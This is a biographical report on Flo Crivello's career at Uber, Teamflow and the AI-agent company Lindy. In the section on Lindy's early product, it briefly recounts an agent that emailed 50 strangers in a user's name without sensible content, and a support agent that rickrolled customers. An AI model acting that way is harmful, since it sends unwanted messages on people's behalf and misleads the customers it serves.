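# Flo Crivello: from Uber to Teamflow and Lindy

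## From France to Uber

Florent "Flo" Crivello is a French-born software engineer who runs Lindy, a San Francisco company that sells AI agents to businesses. He previously worked at Uber and then founded Teamflow, which made a virtual office for remote teams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Lindy grew out of Teamflow's failure, and Crivello publicly warns about the dangers of advanced AI while selling products that depend on it. In this report, a large language model is an AI system that is trained on text, produces text, and can choose actions when connected to software tools. An AI agent is software that uses such a model to carry out tasks in other programs, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. A funding round is a sale of company shares to venture investors, usually starting with a "seed" round and followed by larger rounds named by letter (Series A, Series B). A pivot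 is a startup's decision to drop its product and use its remaining money and staff to build another.

### France

Crivello studied computing at SUPINFO, a private French school. The Org's *Flo Crivello*, a published CV, lists a *licence* (the French three-year degree) and a master's there, both dated 2008 to 2013. His earliest jobs included working as a software engineer at SmartFocus and running his own company, Indri, which is probably the small Paris development agency he mentions whenever he explains why he left France.

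He gave the fullest explanation on the podcast of Notable Capital, a venture firm. At 17 he read *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's 1957 novel about industrialists who walk out on a society that taxes and despises them, and it stayed with him. Running the agency later seemed to confirm the book's view. Taxes were very high, the rules made it hard to build anything, and employers got, in his words, "contempt and hatred" in return for providing jobs. He was a libertarian in a country where, he says, people barely understood the word. On election night in May 2012, he watched the Socialist François Hollande win the presidency and decided he couldn't stay. About three months later he was in San Francisco with no money, no job, no contacts and not much English. He calls the move the best decision of his life.

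Crivello told that story to an American investor more than a decade afterwards. In an earlier essay, *Go West, Young Man*, from about 2018, he said he moved to San Francisco for jobs, salaries and ambitious company, and didn't mention Hollande or French taxes. But he was already discussing politics by 2020, when he recorded the Village Global podcast *Silicon Valley, Libertarianism, and Lessons From Uber with Flo Crivello* soon after leaving Uber. Its agenda included libertarianism and the differences between France and the United States. He probably had both sets of reasons and chooses which to give depending on the audience.

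The two accounts also disagree about when he closed the agency. In the interview, he had closed it by the time he moved, but in the essay he closed it shortly afterwards because "remote is hard". The essay is more reliable because it was written closer to the events and the detail is less flattering to him. By its account, the difficulty of remote work had already ended one of his businesses before he founded Teamflow, a virtual-office company.

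The dates are harder to settle. A move in the summer of 2012 fits most of what he has written. In the 2018 essay he says he moved six years earlier, and in a list of his favorite books of 2017 he mentions five years in the Bay Area. That date also fits his age, since he remembers being 19 or 20 on election night and 23 when he joined Uber in 2015. But his CV lists him at SUPINFO from 2008 to 2013, a year after he would have left France. Those dates match the five years that a *licence* and a master's normally take together. He may have finished the degree from California, or he may have left early and listed its nominal dates. The CV also implies that he started at about 16, which is young but possible.

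### The checklist

Crivello moved in order to start a company, but waited almost eight years to do it. He had no safety net, so he made a list of what he needed first, which he described to Notable Capital: good English, a green card, a network, savings and the necessary skills. The green card mattered because a foreigner on a work visa generally depends on the employer who sponsors it, and founding a company means leaving that employer.

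Early in his American career, according to his CV, Crivello worked as an iOS engineer (a programmer of iPhone apps) at a company called Kwarter, and from 2014 he managed the San Francisco chapter of while42, a network of French engineers abroad. He joined Uber in 2015, according to the *About* page on his website.

The skills item on the list explains Crivello's one major change of direction in these years, from engineering to product management. A product manager decides which features are worth building and is responsible for whether anyone uses them, which is much closer to a founder's job than building the features. AI Engineer's conference biography, *Flo Crivello*, also describes the switch as preparation for founding a company.

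He now advises against this approach, which he calls a "deferred life plan", and wishes he had started a couple of years earlier. But it is hard to know how he would have done without the savings and contacts.

### Three projects at Uber

His first team at Uber worked on the driver app. By his account, the company was about five years old and the app still did not show drivers how much they had earned, so they asked customer support. Crivello noticed the stream of nearly identical support tickets, asked why nobody had fixed this, and was told to go ahead and do it. He did, and he told Notable Capital that drivers loved the change but that he doesn't remember any measured results.

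Product School's *Florent Crivello*, a speaker biography from a training company for product managers, makes the same work sound more planned. According to the biography, he "led the earnings tab part of the driver app's first rewrite", and later the "learning hub" of the second rewrite, along with the infrastructure that let any team at Uber show drivers instructions. The biography credits that platform with a single-digit percentage rise in "conversion to 20 trips", presumably the share of new drivers who complete 20 trips, and with more than $30 million in extra revenue. Speakers tend to supply their own biographies, and this one gives no baseline or method for its numbers, so they are little more than claims about scale.

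Uber Works began at one of the dinners Uber served at the office at about 8:45 each evening. Crivello sat next to a data scientist he didn't know, who had an idea for an Uber of staffing agencies, an app through which businesses could find workers for individual shifts. They were still talking at 10:30. They pitched the idea to a few people higher up, who told them to spend a couple of million dollars on it and report back. The group rented an Airbnb in place of an office, flew to Los Angeles, hired workers and built the app themselves.

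The podcast's automatic transcript gives the data scientist's name as "already Scott", but other details suggest he is Andrey Liscovich, and the inference is fairly safe. Crivello adds that the man later played a part in the war in Ukraine. The Irish Times (2022) credits Liscovich, who grew up in Zaporizhzhia, with starting the Uber Works division. Harvard Kennedy School describes how the former Uber Works chief executive returned to his besieged hometown after the Russian invasion and volunteered.

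Crivello was a founding member of Uber Works, not its head. According to the speaker biography, the work began in 2018, and he secured the funding, recruited the team, led development of the apps for workers and businesses, and took the service past $10 million in annual revenue. A staffing firm's revenue usually includes the wages it pays workers, so this figure does not measure profit. Uber Works formally launched in Chicago and Miami in 2019, according to Staffing Industry Analysts' *Andrey Liscovich* (2020).

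The third project was JUMP Starter, which paid gig workers to recharge the electric bikes and scooters that Uber rented out through its JUMP business. According to the biography, Crivello started and expanded the program, and it cut the total costs of Uber's bike and scooter business by a double-digit percentage. That would be a large effect for one program, but it is plausible because charging is among the main running costs of such a fleet.

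Crivello also believed in the product. In *Five Promises of Micromobility*, an essay he wrote while a product manager at Uber, he said he was more excited about what small electric vehicles would do to cities over 20 years than about self-driving cars. He argued partly from energy efficiency. A gasoline engine turns about 35 percent of its fuel's energy into motion, and only about 5 percent of that moves the passenger, because the rest moves the car. That means 1.75 percent of the energy does useful work. An electric scooter converts about 85 percent of its energy and weighs around 30 pounds, so its figure is above 70 percent, some forty times better. This comparison favors scooters because it counts the losses inside a car's engine but not those at the power station that charges the battery. It also omits the trips people make to collect and charge the scooters, which JUMP Starter paid for.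 Correcting for both would probably leave scooters with a large advantage, though less than fortyfold.

Some accounts inflate Crivello's titles at Uber. The Org lists Senior Software Engineer and Technical Lead, Founding Member of Uber Works, and Head of Product for JUMP Starter. Product School shortens the last to "Head of Product at Uber", which suggests he was responsible for the whole company's products. Crivello himself writes only that he was a PM there.

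Neither business lasted long at Uber. In May 2020, with the pandemic keeping riders at home, Uber handed JUMP to the scooter company Lime as part of an investment in Lime. The same month, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told staff that it would pursue "strategic alternatives" for Uber Works, which usually means a sale or a closure. Crivello had already worked through his checklist and left, planning to take six months off to go backpacking in Southeast Asia.

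### What he took from Uber

Crivello sums up what Uber taught him as "agency", by which he means acting on a problem without waiting for someone to assign it. He thinks people can't really grasp the idea until they have lived it. At 23, he was surrounded by colleagues about his age, and Uber gave them enormous sums for seemingly impossible tasks. He says it mostly worked.

Crivello had to unlearn Uber's approach to money, which can't work for a startup that lives on one funding round at a time. He says Uber had "infinite money" and everyone's first reflex was to ask whether spending could solve a problem. He remembers an instruction from Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, to expand as fast as possible and not worry about the rest.

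The two lessons are hard to separate, and Crivello partly admits this when he says that money can be what unblocks agency. Uber Works is his favorite example of people acting on their own initiative, but it is also an example of a company giving millions of dollars to two employees with an idea. The driver app is better evidence for a lesson that applies elsewhere, because it took somebody reading support tickets and being annoyed by them, which costs nothing. In 2018, his team at Uber also had to coordinate its response to an outage through scattered calls and messages, an experience that later helped inspire Teamflow, according to AI Engineer.

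### Essays and Twitter

Throughout his years at Uber, Crivello wrote essays on his website about business strategy, cities, books and technology. The most personal, *Go West, Young Man*, makes a partly financial case for moving to San Francisco. A new software engineer earned about $110,000 there, against about $52,000 in France. Adjusted for living costs, which were 46 percent higher in San Francisco than in Paris, the French salary was equivalent to about $76,000 in San Francisco, less than many interns made. The essay also acknowledges the rent, the tech monoculture and the filthy streets. It ends by arguing that roots only get deeper with time. Friends who had promised to follow him when the moment was right had not come six years later, and a couple of them now regretted it. In 2024 he told the hosts of Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, a podcast for AI engineers, that he would now write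 a more extreme version, arguing that anyone in tech who isn't in San Francisco lacks either judgment or ambition.

*The Efficiency-Destroying Magic of Tidying Up* takes its main idea from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. It argues that people in charge mistake complexity for chaos, and that the order they impose makes a system easier to understand from above but worse for the people inside it. Crivello's office example is a manager who finds a dozen teams using a dozen project-management tools and forces them all onto one, without asking why they had chosen differently. He suggests first asking, among other things, how old the system is and whether the people complaining about the mess are insiders or outsiders. The essay had readers outside his own circle, and *The inefficiency of order. The efficiency (and beauty) of chaos*, a 2019 blog post about it, called it "clear, convincing,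 and compact".

Two of the other essays relate to what he did next. In one, Crivello argued that people first use any new technology the way they used the old one, as when early television filmed radio talks. He thought remote work was stuck at this stage, as ordinary office work with worse picture and sound, and would replace the office only once somebody found ways of working native to it. In the other, he disputed the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that AI could not improve itself explosively. Crivello warned readers that the subject was outside his competence, then argued that it could, partly because anyone who builds one machine smarter than a human can run a million copies of it.

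Crivello posts on Twitter, now X, as @Altimor, the name of an elf magician he played in Dungeons & Dragons at about 11. He calls the account his biggest career asset, apart from his company. In an interview for SaaS Club's *How to Position Your AI SaaS for Early Adopters*, he said that before he had a company, he would rather have removed Uber from his résumé than lost the account. His method was to post often, with a target of 20 posts a day, and a script on his server emailed him his daily count.

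Crivello's essay *Nobody Cares* argues that people should keep posting because bad posts go unnoticed and do almost no harm, while good ones spread and can bring large benefits. He acknowledges some downside, counting at least three times when a Twitter mob had come after him, none with any material effect on his career.

According to the same essay, he had posted almost 14,000 times after ten years on the site, which is fewer than four times a day. SaaS Club's show notes say he tweeted 20 times a day "for years", but at least up to that point, 20 was a target rather than an average. He told Latent Space that the investor Marc Andreessen had also boosted him early on and "really made my account". He had an audience by March 2023, when a single video on Twitter brought Lindy a waitlist of 70,000 people.

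## Teamflow and the decision to abandon it

### An outage, an essay and a hobby

Crivello has often told the story of how Teamflow began, and he doesn't always start in the same place. In August 2021, when he was selling the product, he started with the 2018 outage at Uber. He told We Work Remotely, a job board with its own podcast, that his team was launching in several cities at once, so he was in San Francisco while colleagues were in Austin, Chicago and Los Angeles. When the service went down, product, operations, design and customer support all had to keep up with a changing situation without being able to gather around a desk. He had been through outages before, but this one left him close to tears, and he concluded that what they were missing was the office. In Refresh Miami's *Ready to work in the metaverse?*, from December 2021, he calls the outage "a day from hell".

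Crivello doesn't mention the outage in his later interviews with SaaS Club and Notable Capital. In them, he starts the story in 2020, when he was on sabbatical, stuck at home because of the pandemic, and writing code, as he usually does when he can't go out. He built a video call in which people could move around, thought it was cool, and used it to see his friends during quarantine. He realized only later that companies everywhere were going remote and might pay for it.

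The versions are reasonably consistent. He told We Work Remotely that after coming home he read "Spatial Interfaces", an essay in which the former Snap designer John Palmer wondered what a spatial Zoom would look like. The outage helps explain why the essay caught his attention. He started coding and had a rough version working by 4 a.m. He also said he had spent about six months of the sabbatical in Europe, and he could easily have planned the backpacking trip to Asia while there.

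An investor friend pushed Crivello to go ahead. In one account, the friend said he was out of his mind not to see a business in it. In another, the friend had a week left to put some money into a startup or pay tax on it, and pleaded with Crivello to take it. Crivello stresses that he never sat down to found a company. That is a little hard to reconcile with *Teamflow (Audio)*, a January 2021 memo by McCormick, a newsletter writer who had invested. The memo mentions a drone-delivery startup and a flying car as Crivello's other ideas at the time. His checklist was complete, so he would probably have started a company around then anyway.

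The company launched in July 2020 under its original name, Huddle. Four engineers built the first usable version in less than three months, working in the product all day as they built it.

### A day on the floor plan

A designer at a 25-person company that has given up its office might open Teamflow in her browser each morning. She and her colleagues appear on webcam in small circles on a floor plan seen from above. She moves with the arrow keys or by dragging her circle. Voices get louder as she approaches a group and softer as she leaves it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Teamflow raises $11M in Series A funding to provide virtual office spaces* (2021). Several conversations can go on in one room, and she can join one by moving over to it.

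She settles in the open area, where people work on their own things within earshot. If she wants to concentrate, she goes into a room and locks the door. If she has a question for an engineer, she drags her circle next to his, asks it and goes back. At eleven her project team meets in its own room, where last week's whiteboard, design file and meeting notes are still open and everyone can work on them at once. At the end of the day a few people stay to play poker or Tetris.

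The furniture in these rooms was the customers' idea. The first version was a blank white canvas, and users kept asking for couches. The team ignored them for a while, then ran a survey showing one plain picture and one furnished one. The furnished one was preferred by 97 percent of respondents. Crivello came to think that people take cues from furniture about how to behave, since a person on a couch looks easier to interrupt than one behind a closed door. When he pitched the venture firm Battery Ventures inside Teamflow, the firm had put a lectern for him at the head of a long table. A partner told him to sit with them instead, which he says changed the tone of the meeting, even though everyone was still a video on a screen.

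Teamflow, with its couches and walls, was an odd product for Crivello to build, given his earlier essay against remote work that imitates the office. It did have some features that no physical office could offer. In its launch post, Teamflow promised unlimited meeting rooms, whiteboards that nobody could wipe and instant travel to any part of the building. But most of the product's appeal came from how much it resembled the offices its customers had just left.

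Teamflow's main contrast was with Zoom. A Zoom call usually needs an appointment, holds one conversation at a time and keeps nothing in the room after it ends. Crivello sorted workplace communication by whether it was text or video, and formal or informal. Email was formal text, Slack was informal text and Zoom was formal video. In an office, in-person conversation had filled the place of informal video, and remote companies had lost it. They were now scheduling calls for things people used to settle in a minute at someone's desk. Battery Ventures gave its own Monday meeting as an example. On Zoom, the partners had taken turns sharing their screens while their attention wandered to other tabs. In Teamflow, the documents for the meeting stayed open in a dedicated room all week.

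Gather, Teamflow's best-known rival, also had people walking around a two-dimensional map, but with a different emphasis. In its Y Combinator directory profile, *Gather*, it presented itself as a place to work, socialize and learn. Crivello wanted Teamflow to be the one for getting work done, and The Hustle's *Teamflow wants to make virtual collaboration feel more like the office* reports that he pointed to its chat and shared whiteboards. This difference later became less clear. By November 2021 he was calling Teamflow a "metaverse for work", and SiliconANGLE's *Teamflow 2.0 brings new features to enhance connectivity for hybrid work* (2021) describes outdoor spaces, game rooms and customers who used it for Dungeons & Dragons.

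### Three rounds in seven months

Teamflow came out of private testing in January 2021 and announced a $3.9 million seed round led by Menlo Ventures. In March, Battery Ventures led an $11 million Series A. In July, Coatue led a $35 million Series B, which brought the total raised to $49.9 million, according to WorkTech's *Teamflow CEO Flo Crivello Discussed Their $35M Series B Funding*. *Teamflow*, a listing in the Spanish startup directory startups.one.gob.es, gives the company's valuation in the Series B as $225 million.

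Investors had some encouraging numbers. At launch, the company reported 50,000 hours of meetings and a waitlist of more than 2,000 companies. Prices started at $15 per person a month, which McCormick put at about 2 percent of the cost of a physical office. By March the company named Autodesk, Disney, Netflix, Shopify and Uber as users. Customer after customer also told Battery Ventures that a small team had started with an hour or two a week, then begun drinking coffee there, and soon was in it all day.

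When Teamflow named a famous company as a customer, it might have meant one team of ten people, since companies usually started with the product that way. The reported time that the average paying customer spent in Teamflow also fell over the year, from eight hours a day, five days a week in March to five hours a day, six days a week in July and six hours a day, five days a week in December. That is a drop from 40 hours a week to 30, although the company may have been measuring different groups. People also leave an office open on their screens whether or not they are talking to anyone in it.

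By late 2021, Teamflow's users had held more than a million hours of meetings. About a thousand people using it 30 hours a week would reach that total between January and September. If the company counted a five-person meeting as one hour, it would have taken several times as many users. Either way, the business was small relative to what investors had put into it.

### The waves

Crivello says Teamflow's growth closely tracked the waves of Covid. Companies signed up when infections rose and offices closed, but growth slowed as infections fell and people went back to the office. When they went back for good, growth went flat. He doesn't say when this happened, but the Omicron variant caused the last big wave of office closures in the winter of 2021–22, so growth was probably flat for much of 2022.

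The investors had considered this risk. McCormick wrote his memo with Dan Doyon, an office-property investor and software founder who insisted that remote work was "not necessarily inevitable" and that landlords, managers and habit would pull people back to the office. Battery was counting on hybrid work. Most of the customers it spoke to expected to return to an office one day but thought they would still need Teamflow because some colleagues would be at home. Crivello also bet on hybrid work as offices began to reopen. SiliconANGLE's *Virtual office startup Teamflow raises $35M in new funding* (2021) presents the company as a way to connect the office with remote staff.

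Hybrid work did arrive, but it didn't save Teamflow, probably because a virtual office is only useful when people are in it. If half the team is in a real building, they will talk to each other in person, and the colleague at home will log in to find an empty map. McCormick had praised the product's network effects, meaning that each person who joined made it more useful to the rest. Each person who stopped using it also made it less useful to those who remained.

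Other companies ran into the same problem. In *$4M/year Discord for work*, a 2026 analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund places Gather, which raised $77 million, and Kumospace, which raised $24 million, in the same wave and says that the whole category collapsed. That makes it hard to blame Teamflow's failure on the details of its product or on its sales team. It does seem fair to blame Crivello for roughly doubling the company while growth was probably flattening, from 27 employees in December 2021 to more than 50 when he gave up on the product.

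### From meeting notes to agents

Lindy grew out of a Teamflow feature. People held meetings in the virtual office, so the company built a tool to record them. By then, OpenAI had opened GPT-3, an early large language model, to outside developers, and Crivello had been following this kind of AI since before GPT-2. His engineers used GPT-3 to summarize the meeting transcripts.

Then the sales team asked him whether the software could update Salesforce too. Salespeople are supposed to record what they learn from each call in Salesforce, a customer database, and they hate doing it. Updating Salesforce takes one more step than writing a summary. The model has to pull out the facts that belong in the database, and ordinary software then writes them into the right fields.

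The engineers built this for their own sales team, then kept having to make it more general. It started with Salesforce, and they extended it to work with any Salesforce field. They wanted to release it to customers, some of whom used HubSpot, a rival database, so it had to work there too. Then someone asked whether it could create tasks in Linear, a program for tracking engineering work. Crivello calls this climbing a "ladder of abstraction". They ended up with a general framework for connecting a model to other programs, and very little of it had to do with meetings.

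Crivello was excited to realize that a model could act. Most people enthusiastic about these systems at the time were interested in the text and pictures they produced, but he objected that the economy isn't made up of copywriters and illustrators. If a model could update a database after a meeting, it could presumably do many other office chores, which led him to the idea of an AI employee. He says this work began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The company was also in touch with Harrison Chase when LangChain, which later became a popular toolkit for building such software, was a free code library and Chase still had another job.

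### One more swing

Crivello decided to abandon Teamflow in early 2023. He told Notable Capital that he came within about an hour of closing the company altogether. He changed his mind because there was a lot of money left, he felt he could make one more attempt, and he already had an idea that excited him.

He then laid off about two thirds of his staff, more than 30 people, including everyone in sales and marketing. The product they had been selling was about to be shut down, and they had nothing yet to sell in its place. He describes the layoffs as among the most painful parts of his career. He says the decision itself was a relief, and that the worst time was the months before it, when he knew things were going badly but hadn't yet acted. Some of those who stayed were sad to see their colleagues go, but by his account they were excited about the new project and tired of trying to revive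 the old one.

Crivello abandoned Teamflow rather than keep it going on the side. He compares a startup to exploring an endless jungle by helicopter. Founders land where the ground looks promising and hack around for a while. If they find nothing there, in his view, they should get back in the helicopter instead of continuing to hack.

He had enough money to start again because he had spent so little. In Thrive Global's *Flo Crivello on how we need to adjust*, an interview from when Teamflow was doing well, he said the company had enough cash to last more than seven years at its current rate of spending. With roughly $50 million raised, that implies spending of about $7 million a year. In July 2025 he told SaaS Club that the vast majority of the money was still in the bank. He thinks a founder's first duty to investors is not to spend their money until there is a good use for it. Lindy is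 legally the same company as Teamflow, so Teamflow's investors now owned part of an AI business.

Teamflow's cash mattered at least as much to the pivot as foresight about AI. A founder with the same idea but only six months of cash would have had to raise more money based on a product that had stopped growing.

### The case against remote work

Crivello also changed his mind about remote work, the idea on which he had built the company. In its Series A announcement, Teamflow had called remote work "the greatest economic transition since the industrial revolution". He had told Thrive Global that companies would never go back to having everyone in one place, and that those unwilling to let people work from anywhere would fail. His own staff were spread around the world, and he had moved to Miami, where the technology scene reminded him of San Francisco ten years earlier.

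By November 2024 he was back in San Francisco and no longer ran a remote company. He admitted to Latent Space that the reversal was a bit embarrassing. He still thought remote work had enormous benefits, since a founder can hire anywhere, nobody commutes and there is no rent. But he thought it made working together much harder, and he had spent three years failing to fix that. Zoom, Gather and dozens of smaller competitors had failed too, so he doubted that software could fix it.

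His main argument is that building software takes a great deal of talk, and that remote work makes this talk slower and rarer. He compares software to an iceberg because users see only a small part of a product. The people building it need a shared understanding of the rest, including what the product fundamentally is, and they develop it by talking. When someone is offline or a screen won't share, the day feels like "walking in molasses".

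He had believed much of this all along. In 2021 he told We Work Remotely that people were twice as productive when they worked within earshot of each other, and he mocked the online happy hours at GitLab, a software company with no offices. He later gave up the belief that software could put remote workers within earshot. That may be too pessimistic. Asplund estimates that Roam, a newer virtual office, had reached $3.9 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2026, though Roam bundles its floor plan with replacements for Zoom, Slack and several other tools.

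Swyx, one of the Latent Space hosts, cited GitLab and Matt Mullenweg's company, which runs the commercial side of WordPress, in response. Both employ more than a thousand people remotely. GitLab had more than 1,200 staff in 65 countries in 2020, according to Fortune (2020), and it spread out its executives so that no office would become the center of power. Swyx added that every company becomes remote once it is big enough, because a second building is remote from the first.

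Crivello replied that the people inside each building are still together. He also said that defenders of remote work all name the same few companies, to which he added Zapier, and that each has an in-person counterpart that did far better. GitLab is much smaller than GitHub. InVision, a remote design company, has closed, while Figma, which worked in person, succeeded. WordPress runs a huge share of the web but makes little money from it.

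This is the weakest part of his case. GitHub had employed many people remotely for years, and in 2023 it announced it would close its offices. GitHub also started three years before GitLab, which is a simpler explanation for its size. He compares only a handful of pairs, so almost anything else about these companies could account for the difference.

He was more convincing when he narrowed the claim. He thinks remote work is fine if a company knows exactly what it wants and only needs it done more cheaply, such as answering support tickets for $1.20 each instead of $1.50. If the company is still working out what to make, he thinks people should be in the same room. He puts Lindy in the second group because nobody had built that kind of product before. But the same was true of Teamflow in 2020, and at the time he cited how quickly four remote engineers had built it as proof that the virtual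 office worked.

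## Building Lindy, 2023 to 2026

### One big prompt

The March 2023 video that launched Lindy was just Crivello talking to a camera. Some of what he showed worked, and some was mock-ups drawn in Figma, a design program. He later told SaaS Club that the video was "almost more like a vision statement". The vision was an AI employee as capable and as easy to direct as a human one. The 70,000 people on the waitlist had signed up for that product, which the company still had to build. Swyx of Latent Space dates the launch of the first version to November 2023.

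Lindy 1.0 gave the user a large, empty text field and a set of tools, such as email. Users typed what they wanted, and the model chose which tools to use and in what order. Agents could also start work on their own. Lindy's early product announcement, *Announcing a new way to create AI employees*, gives the example of a "Competitive Intel Manager" that ran every month and sent a new report.

Very little of this worked reliably. In his demo, Crivello had asked Lindy to find 50 software engineers in San Francisco and invite them to join his startup. When users tried the same thing, Lindy emailed 50 strangers in the user's name with a message like "the user wants me to send an email to 50 software engineers". Crivello was mortified and offered refunds, but most of the users found it funny. They had signed up for something they saw on Twitter, and some were paying a couple of hundred dollars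 a month mainly to see where it would go. However, users didn't keep using Lindy.

Part of the trouble was that when the company started, the models could take in only about 4,000 tokens (short words or parts of words) at once. By late 2024, Lindy's own standing instructions were longer than that. The text field was also a problem. Crivello had always defended text as an interface, but after watching customers use it, he estimated that 60 or 70 percent of their prompts meant nothing, even to him.

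For a long time the company assumed that better models would fix all this. Then a large prospective customer sent a list of the exact tasks it needed done, and they had to work every time. Lindy 1.0 couldn't do them and had no prospect of doing so. The product was bringing in around $100,000 a month, but Crivello decided to rebuild it from scratch, about a year after he had scrapped Teamflow. Investors praised him for never being afraid to destroy his entire existing business, though he didn't immediately recognize the remark as praise.

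### On rails

Lindy 2.0 replaced the text field with a diagram of boxes and arrows. Crivello explained the difference to Latent Space with the example of a company that wants an agent to answer support tickets in Zendesk, a customer-service program. In 1.0, the company would write a prompt asking the agent to check its help articles before replying, and hope that it did. In 2.0, the user sets up a workflow that starts when a ticket arrives. Ordinary software searches the help articles, then a model writes a reply using the results. The search happens every time, though the model can still write a bad answer.

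The model is useful where ordinary software breaks easily. Crivello owned some rental properties in the south of France and wanted each booking email logged in a spreadsheet. A conventional program would have to pick the dates and amounts out of the email's code, and would fail whenever the booking site changed its layout. His agent recognized a booking email in one step and added a row in the next, using a short prompt for each column to determine what to extract.

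Fixed steps didn't prevent every embarrassing mistake. When a customer asked for video tutorials, which Lindy didn't have, its support agent rickrolled them by sending a link to the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". The company found three or four earlier cases in its logs. It fixed the problem by adding a line to the agent's instructions telling it not to do this, which was more or less how Lindy 1.0 had worked.

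The rebuilt product was much less like an employee, and Crivello was open about that. The Cognitive Revolution's *Living Lindy*, a podcast interview with him, describes most successful "AI agents" of the time as workflows whose structure a human had designed. He changed the pitch to match, since "AI employee" had invited customers to compare a broken product with a person. He now pitched Lindy as the "Zapier of AI", after the service that connects office programs with simple if-this-then-that rules. He took the idea from Notion, which struggled when it sold itself as a kit for building software and succeeded once it looked like a note-taking app. An early tagline, "if Zapier and ChatGPT had a baby", didn't last because many visitors had never heard of Zapier.

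Lindy 2.0 took off, though accounts differ on when. SaaS Club's show notes give the date as May 2024, but in the interview the host says October and Crivello doesn't correct it. October is much more likely, because Crivello told Latent Space in November 2024 that work on 2.0 had started about six months earlier and that users had been getting it for about two months. May is therefore roughly when the rebuild began. He also remembers growth jumping five days after a quiet release, when MattVidPro, a YouTube reviewer who was already a paying customer, made an enthusiastic video about it. By July 2025, Lindy's annual revenue was in the "high seven figures", between $5 million and $10 million, up from little more than $1 million before the rebuild.

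### From builder to assistant

Users still had to draw the diagrams, and by 2025 Crivello thought this was the main thing holding agents back. Lindy 3.0, released around the start of August 2025, let users describe an agent in plain language and have the software build it. One sample request in his launch post, *Lindy 3.0* (2025), was for an agent that monitors competitors' prices and sends a weekly update. Users were again typing into a text box, as they had in 1.0, but the text was now a request to build an agent rather than more or less the whole agent.

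The other big addition was Autopilot, which gave each agent its own computer in the cloud. Lindy already advertised more than 6,000 integrations, but an integration usually covers only some of what a program can do, and many programs have none. With Autopilot, an agent could read the screen and operate the program as a person would. A refund agent, for example, could look up an order, answer the customer and process the refund. Teams could also now share agents and manage them centrally. Crivello returned to the old pitch, and the post's full title invited readers to meet their first AI employee.

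Lindy Assistant, which launched on February 12, 2026, according to Product Hunt's *Lindy*, removed the building step. It sorts the user's email, researches people before meetings, summarizes the meetings afterwards and handles scheduling, mostly without being asked. Users can text it through iMessage. It does far less than an employee would, but almost every office worker has these tasks to do.

Small errors matter in scheduling, though, and this year's Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, tended to get dates wrong by one day. Crivello describes Lindy's fix in *Lindy Teammate*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Lindy requires the model to write the weekday with every date, as in "Tuesday, July 28", and a few lines of ordinary code check that the two match. A second model prompt reviews other actions before they go ahead. He says that even asking the model "are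 you sure?" improves its test results, and that Lindy's version of the question is about 10,000 tokens long.

### The Anthropic bill

Lindy mostly used Claude for this work. Crivello told NPR in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic was "by far" the company's largest expense, ahead of the payroll for more than two dozen people. In June 2026 he announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions* reports that an American company hosts the model in the United States. Crivello also wants the United States to ban Chinese models.

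Lindy had looked for savings like this before. Mistral AI's *Lindy* (2026) quotes Crivello saying that Mistral's model cost about 80 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was long obsolete by 2026, so the quotation is probably a couple of years older than the page's date. The DeepSeek move was much bigger, and one of the engineers who worked on it wrote a good account of it.

In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, that engineer, Škvorc (2026), describes first replaying real tasks through several cheaper models. The results depended partly on which company hosted the model, perhaps because some hosts ran compressed versions. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had done well in these tests but failed almost immediately with real users. One said it felt as if their Lindy had had brain surgery overnight. DeepSeek's small "Flash" version did best. The team adjusted its prompts until the scores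 roughly matched those of the old setup. It then switched a small share of users, including its own staff, to the new model, and kept increasing the share as long as people kept using the product.

Škvorc is more careful than his boss about the result. He says that "most" traffic moved, and that Claude still runs when a user picks it or a harder task needs it. He also says retention takes at least a few weeks to judge. His account of the May and June migration is dated June 9, so it was early to be sure that users hadn't noticed.

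Costs on the traffic that moved fell by about 90 percent, consistent with the "10x cheaper" figure Crivello gave NPR. In the July interview, however, he said that DeepSeek Flash is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a hundred times cheaper. Even if Lindy lost half of that advantage to other inefficiencies, he said, it would pay $1,000 instead of $50,000. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also reports a hundredfold gap, but between DeepSeek and Opus 5, a costlier Claude model than Sonnet. The 90 percent saving Lindy measured would reduce a $50,000 bill to $5,000. A likely reason for the difference, which Crivello himself gives, is that DeepSeek often needs more attempts to find something that works, and each attempt uses more tokens.

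Crivello told CNBC that the switch was "a matter of survival for the business", according to Quartz (2026). A year earlier he had said that most of the company's money was still in the bank, so Lindy was probably not about to run out of money. But its model bill grew with every customer, so growth alone wouldn't have solved the cost problem.

### A colleague in Slack

DeepSeek was good enough for Lindy Assistant because the tasks were easy. As Crivello puts it, "You don't need God to schedule your meetings." The next product, Lindy Teammate, was harder. Launched in the summer of 2026, it is a single agent that a whole company shares in Slack. Employees can also talk to it privately. According to AI Engineer's *AI assistants and workflow automation*, a named person must approve any action with an outside effect, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it.

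Crivello compares earlier assistants to emailing Word documents and Teammate to everyone working in one Google Doc. He thinks that what an agent knows about a company now matters more than how clever it is. His example is the great mathematician John von Neumann, who would be less useful on his first day at a company than an ordinary coworker because nobody would have had time to explain the job to him.

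Teammate therefore starts by reading all the company's documents and its entire Slack history, which for a team of 20 comes to between three and five million tokens. After that, a separate memory agent runs about every 15 minutes, reads what is new and updates a set of text files. It puts public material in the team's files and private material in each person's own files. It also keeps notes on how to do its job, and Crivello says it learned on its own to ignore the Slack channels that fill up with automatic log messages.

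In an argument about privacy, some of the staff wanted a third, more secret level of memory, but Crivello thought two were enough. They settled on letting users open the main memory file and write in what the agent should never remember. This is easy to inspect, but it depends on the model following a written instruction. The company had built 2.0 because models didn't always follow such instructions.

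### Two billion tokens

The files hold what the memory agent selected. Teammate also needs access to the original material, and Crivello is proudest of this part of the design.

It began as a way to handle oversized results. A search in another program might return 100,000 tokens, enough to confuse the agent and raise the cost. Lindy puts the result in what it calls a context bucket and gives the main agent only a short summary. A second agent holds the full text and can answer the main agent's questions about it.

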